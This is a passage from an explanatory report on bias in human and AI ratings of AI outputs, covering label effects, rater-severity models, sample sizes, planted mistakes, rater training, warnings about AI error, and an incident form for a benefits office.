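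2. Hide the source of the output where it is irrelevant. Experiments support this, because labels often change people's judgements.
3. Where raters can't avoid knowing the source, randomise the label on a subset of outputs and measure its effect. Researchers have tested this as a way of measuring bias, but apparently not as a way of correcting training data.
4. Plant mistakes of known severity, in both directions. Goulas and colleagues did this with harsh and lenient school marks, but using it on preference labels is an extension by reasoning.
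5. Rerun the input to see whether a mistake recurs, instead of asking raters to guess. Reruns are a tested way of measuring recurrence, but nobody has checked raters' guesses against them.

### Asking three questions

A caseworker who rates a letter 2 out of 5 may mean that a figure in it is badly wrong, that the system will get it wrong again, or that somebody should have known better. If the office asks about severity, recurrence and blame separately, it can pass just the severity rating to the reward model, since training already accounts for how often a mistake occurs.

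The office should ask raters about severity first, before they decide on a cause. The extra questions might still make raters more suspicious of the next letter, so the office could ask a random half of the raters only about severity and compare the two groups' severity scores.

The question about cause needs a "don't know" option, but raters may not use it if an AI tool suggests an answer. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy only partly restored that willingness. An office that uses AI to draft incident reports should therefore have staff record the cause before they see the draft.

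### Hiding the source

Hiding the source is practical when raters compare human and AI work. For *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), three researchers scored feedback on students' answers without knowing whether a teaching assistant or an AI had written it. They first practised on batches of 20, half from each source, to align their standards. No group scored the same feedback with labels, so the study doesn't measure how much bias hiding the source prevented.

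Raters who produce preference labels usually know that both answers come from AI, but they don't need to know which model or version wrote each one, or how that model did on earlier tasks. AI judges don't need this information either. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), three models scored blog posts higher when they were labelled as Claude's and lower when they were labelled as Gemini's, whichever model had written them.

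Raters may guess the source even when it is hidden. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people picked out the AI text in a pair 55.4% of the time, or 65.1% if they learned after each guess whether they were right. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that these frequent users detect AI text accurately, so the raters with the most AI experience may be the hardest to blind. An office can check for this by asking raters to guess the source after scoring.

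### A model of what goes into a rating

The following model separates the bias from the other things that affect a rating:

rating = *q* + *s* + *a* × AI + *d* × AI × error + noise

"AI" is 1 if the rater believes an AI produced the output and 0 otherwise. "Error" is 1 if the output contains a particular type of mistake, such as an impossible date, and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Meaning | When one rater compares two AI answers |
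|---|---|---|
| *q*: output quality | How good the output is, after a fair deduction for mistakes | Remains, as it should |
| *s*: rater severity | How far this rater scores above or below other raters | Cancels out |
| *a*: effect of the AI label | What the label adds to or takes off any output | Cancels out |
| *d*: label-by-error interaction | What the label adds or takes off on top of that when the output contains this mistake | Remains if only one answer contains the mistake |
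| Noise | Whatever varies from one rating to the next | Averages out over many labels |

The interaction, *d*, is therefore the term that distorts training on comparisons. A developer can't estimate it from ordinary preference labels because every answer comes from AI, so the labels always combine the fair deduction for a silly mistake about a date with any unfair extra deduction. Separating the two deductions requires an experiment in which some raters see the mistake without the AI label.

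Rater severity matters when developers use absolute scores and different raters score different systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, estimated the severity of 15 raters who had given 6,312 ratings to news summaries for OpenAI. They used the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the rater together. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems, but two systems trained on human feedback overtook it after the correction for severity. Unusually severe raters had scored one of those two systems.

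Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each system separately because they couldn't estimate a single version for all of them, so the new ranking is tentative. The method also requires raters to score some of the same items. If only one caseworker scores a batch of letters, low scores could mean either a harsh caseworker or bad letters.

Correcting for a rater's overall severity doesn't remove bias that makes them harsher towards some targets than others. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that models of rater severity usually assume a rater is equally severe towards everyone, which is unrealistic if the rater is biased against some. Severity can also drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes, so one calibration session at the start of a project isn't enough.

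Human feedback can be very noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. AI judges can be far more consistent, though they can still be biased. Two runs of the AI rater in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) agreed almost perfectly.

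### Measuring the interaction

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) is a rough test of the prediction that an AI label lowers ratings more when the work contains a visible mistake. In the study, 505 US adults rated the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

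| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with similar ratings under every label. So *a* was close to zero, while *d* was about −0.8 for the AI label compared with the human one. On its face, this is the pattern attribution bias would produce.

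The group without labels rated flawed comments slightly lower than the AI-label group did, so the human label made people more lenient, rather than the AI label making them harsher. People who saw a human label, with or without AI assistance, also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they read less carefully. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask what had caused the bad reasoning, and a fallacy isn't the same kind of mistake as a wrong sum. Still, if the result carries over to raters who compare two AI answers, knowing that both came from AI may add little to the penalty for a flaw.

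An office that runs such a test should give each rater only one kind of label. Haverals and Martin kept their groups separate so that participants wouldn't notice the manipulation, and the group without labels saw no mention of AI. Their original labels contrasted "GPT-4" with a famous author, but AI judges showed much the same bias when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The office should tell raters about any false labels afterwards, as Nahar and colleagues did.

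If the office finds that *d* is −0.4 for silly dates, the figure invented earlier for the letter dated 31 June, adding back 0.4 raises that letter's lead over the other one from 0.1 to the fair 0.5. The developer would include the −0.4 while fitting the reward model and leave it out when scoring new answers. The correction follows from the mathematics, but nobody has tried it on real labels. If the true value of *d* is zero, the same correction trains the system to give too little weight to dates.

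### How many raters it takes

For two groups of raters who each give one rating, the standard formula is:

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ difference²

The difference is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 0.2 needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or about 392 raters per group and 784 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.5, roughly the gap in expected recurrence at the hotel check-in, needs about 63 per group.

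Having each rater score several letters reduces the number of raters needed, but only up to a point, because a harsh rater scores every letter harshly. If a rater's scores for different letters correlate at 0.3, having each rater score ten letters lowers the number from 392 to about 145. Even with unlimited letters, the study would need about 118 raters. The letters also need to vary, because a result based on one letter applies only to that letter.

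Those figures are for the simple label effect, *a*. The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes about 549 raters per group if each rater scores one flawed letter and one sound one, with the same correlation of 0.3. If each rater scores only one letter, it takes four groups of 784 raters.

### Planted mistakes and reruns

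A label experiment shows that two groups of readers disagree, but not which group is right. If the flawed comments in Nahar and colleagues' study deserved a rating of 2.4, the readers who saw a human label were too lenient, and if they deserved 3.4, the other readers were too harsh. Researchers can determine which group is right by planting mistakes, if experts agree beforehand on how many points each mistake should lose.

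The benefits office could plant one letter awarding £341 and another awarding £483, which are £71 below and £71 above the correct figure. A third letter could have the right award but give a date of 31 June. If raters deduct more for the date than for the missing £71, they are reacting to how conspicuous the mistake is. If they do so only when they think an AI wrote the letter, the label is also affecting their ratings.

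Reruns can then test beliefs about recurrence. Before anyone reruns a file, raters estimate how many of 20 new runs will contain the mistake. If their average estimate is 16 and the mistake appears in 9, they have overestimated by 7. One such overestimate could be chance, but an average overestimate of 7 across a hundred different mistakes would be attribution bias. This test needs no human comparison group and adds little expense beyond the computing time.

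### Training raters and showing them the answers

Explaining attribution bias to raters may reduce the bias without making their ratings more accurate. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) describes a type of training for workplace appraisals that teaches people about common rating errors. It can reduce those errors but sometimes makes ratings less accurate. A rater who has heard that people are too harsh on AI could simply add a point to every rating.

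Frame-of-reference training has a better record. Raters score examples, compare their scores with experts' and discuss the differences until they share a standard. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled over four times as many studies as an earlier meta-analysis and found that this training improved rating accuracy by about 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 in the earlier analysis.

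Results from medical schools are less encouraging. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies in which most calibration sessions used the frame-of-reference approach. Some studies found modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or harsher marking. The benefits seemed clearest for borderline performances. None of this research concerned AI outputs, but outputs with planted mistakes and agreed deductions would make good training examples.

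The evidence for giving people feedback on a model's accuracy is more direct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

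People evidently couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one by talking to it. Raters who never learn whether an answer was correct are in a similar position, although they judge answers instead of taking advice. A developer could thoroughly check a sample of answers and show raters what they missed.

### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

Apologies and explanations are meant to restore trust after a mistake, whereas warnings are meant to limit trust beforehand. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue samples showed an invented disease, which depended on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI advised them on the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same proportions of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25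 more samples without the AI.

The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI advice | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% … correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% … wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
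| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning as in 2 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice at any stage | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the error rate works better than stressing accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the groups given those two messages was far from significant. The general warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, it made no detectable difference while the AI was giving advice, and both groups with AI advice did far worse than people working alone. Once the AI was off, warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never had its advice, while unwarned participants still did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence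 that the warning protected people is weak.

In the first experiment, participants who read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate (22.3%, when the true rate was 16.7%), yet they copied its mistakes most often. Knowing the error rate apparently doesn't help people much if they don't know which cases the AI gets wrong. This AI kept failing on one type of sample, and none of the warnings named that type. A more specific warning might work better, though Vicente and Matute didn't test one.

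Other evidence on warnings is mixed at best. Requarth (2026) writes in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that research finds no benefit from warning users about a biased AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person experiment on a permanent disclaimer and two other measures, and concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), repetition also weakens warnings because people start to treat them as background text.

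### When a correction does harm

Hiding or cancelling a label makes judgements worse if the label carries true information. Suppose that 20% of the AI system's letters are wrong and 10% of the clerks' are, and that a caseworker notices something unusual that doubles the odds of a mistake. The chance of a mistake is then 33% for an AI letter and 18% for a clerk's. A caseworker who doesn't know the source, and sees equal numbers of each, would put both at 26%, which is too low for the AI letter and too high for the clerk's.

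A label can also help people know what to look for. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) notes that people often report reading AI text more critically and checking it for invented facts. Hiding the source therefore makes more sense when a rater is scoring the quality of a finished text than when a caseworker has to catch mistakes before a letter goes out.

Increasing people's trust in an AI is not an improvement if they can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI added explanations and separate advice for each type of data, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). The share of good decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because most of the advice was correct. If people behaved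 the same way with an AI that was right 40% of the time, the share would fall from 53.4% to 52.2%.

Warnings can also make people trust AI too little. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. The warnings in their own first experiment didn't make people reject correct advice, but the task was so easy that people could do it without help.

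### An incident form

An incident form can apply the same principle by having people describe what happened first and name a cause afterwards. The example below uses an invented case, the letter that awarded £341 instead of £412. The form has not been tested.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Award model 4.1, installed 3 March |
| Full input | Complete claim file and office instructions, attached unaltered; the second payslip is a blurred scan |
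| Settings | Random sampling on; tax-table lookup on and working |
| Operator action | Caseworker approved the letter without opening the payslips |
| Number of reruns | 20 with the same file; 20 with a clean scan of the payslip |
| Number of recurrences | 18 with the same file; 0 with the clean scan |
| Cause (complete last) | Illegible scan; the system did not flag it |

Without the reruns, an investigator could plausibly have written "AI can't handle second jobs" or "staff error". The mistake recurred 18 times, so it wasn't a one-off chance result. It didn't occur in any of the 20 runs with a clean scan, which points to the payslip rather than the second-job rule as the cause, although that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%.

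The office should repair the scanner, but the system is also partly at fault, because it guessed when a careful clerk would have asked for a better copy. To find out whether it always guesses, the office would have to give it other illegible payslips and count how often it asks for a better copy.
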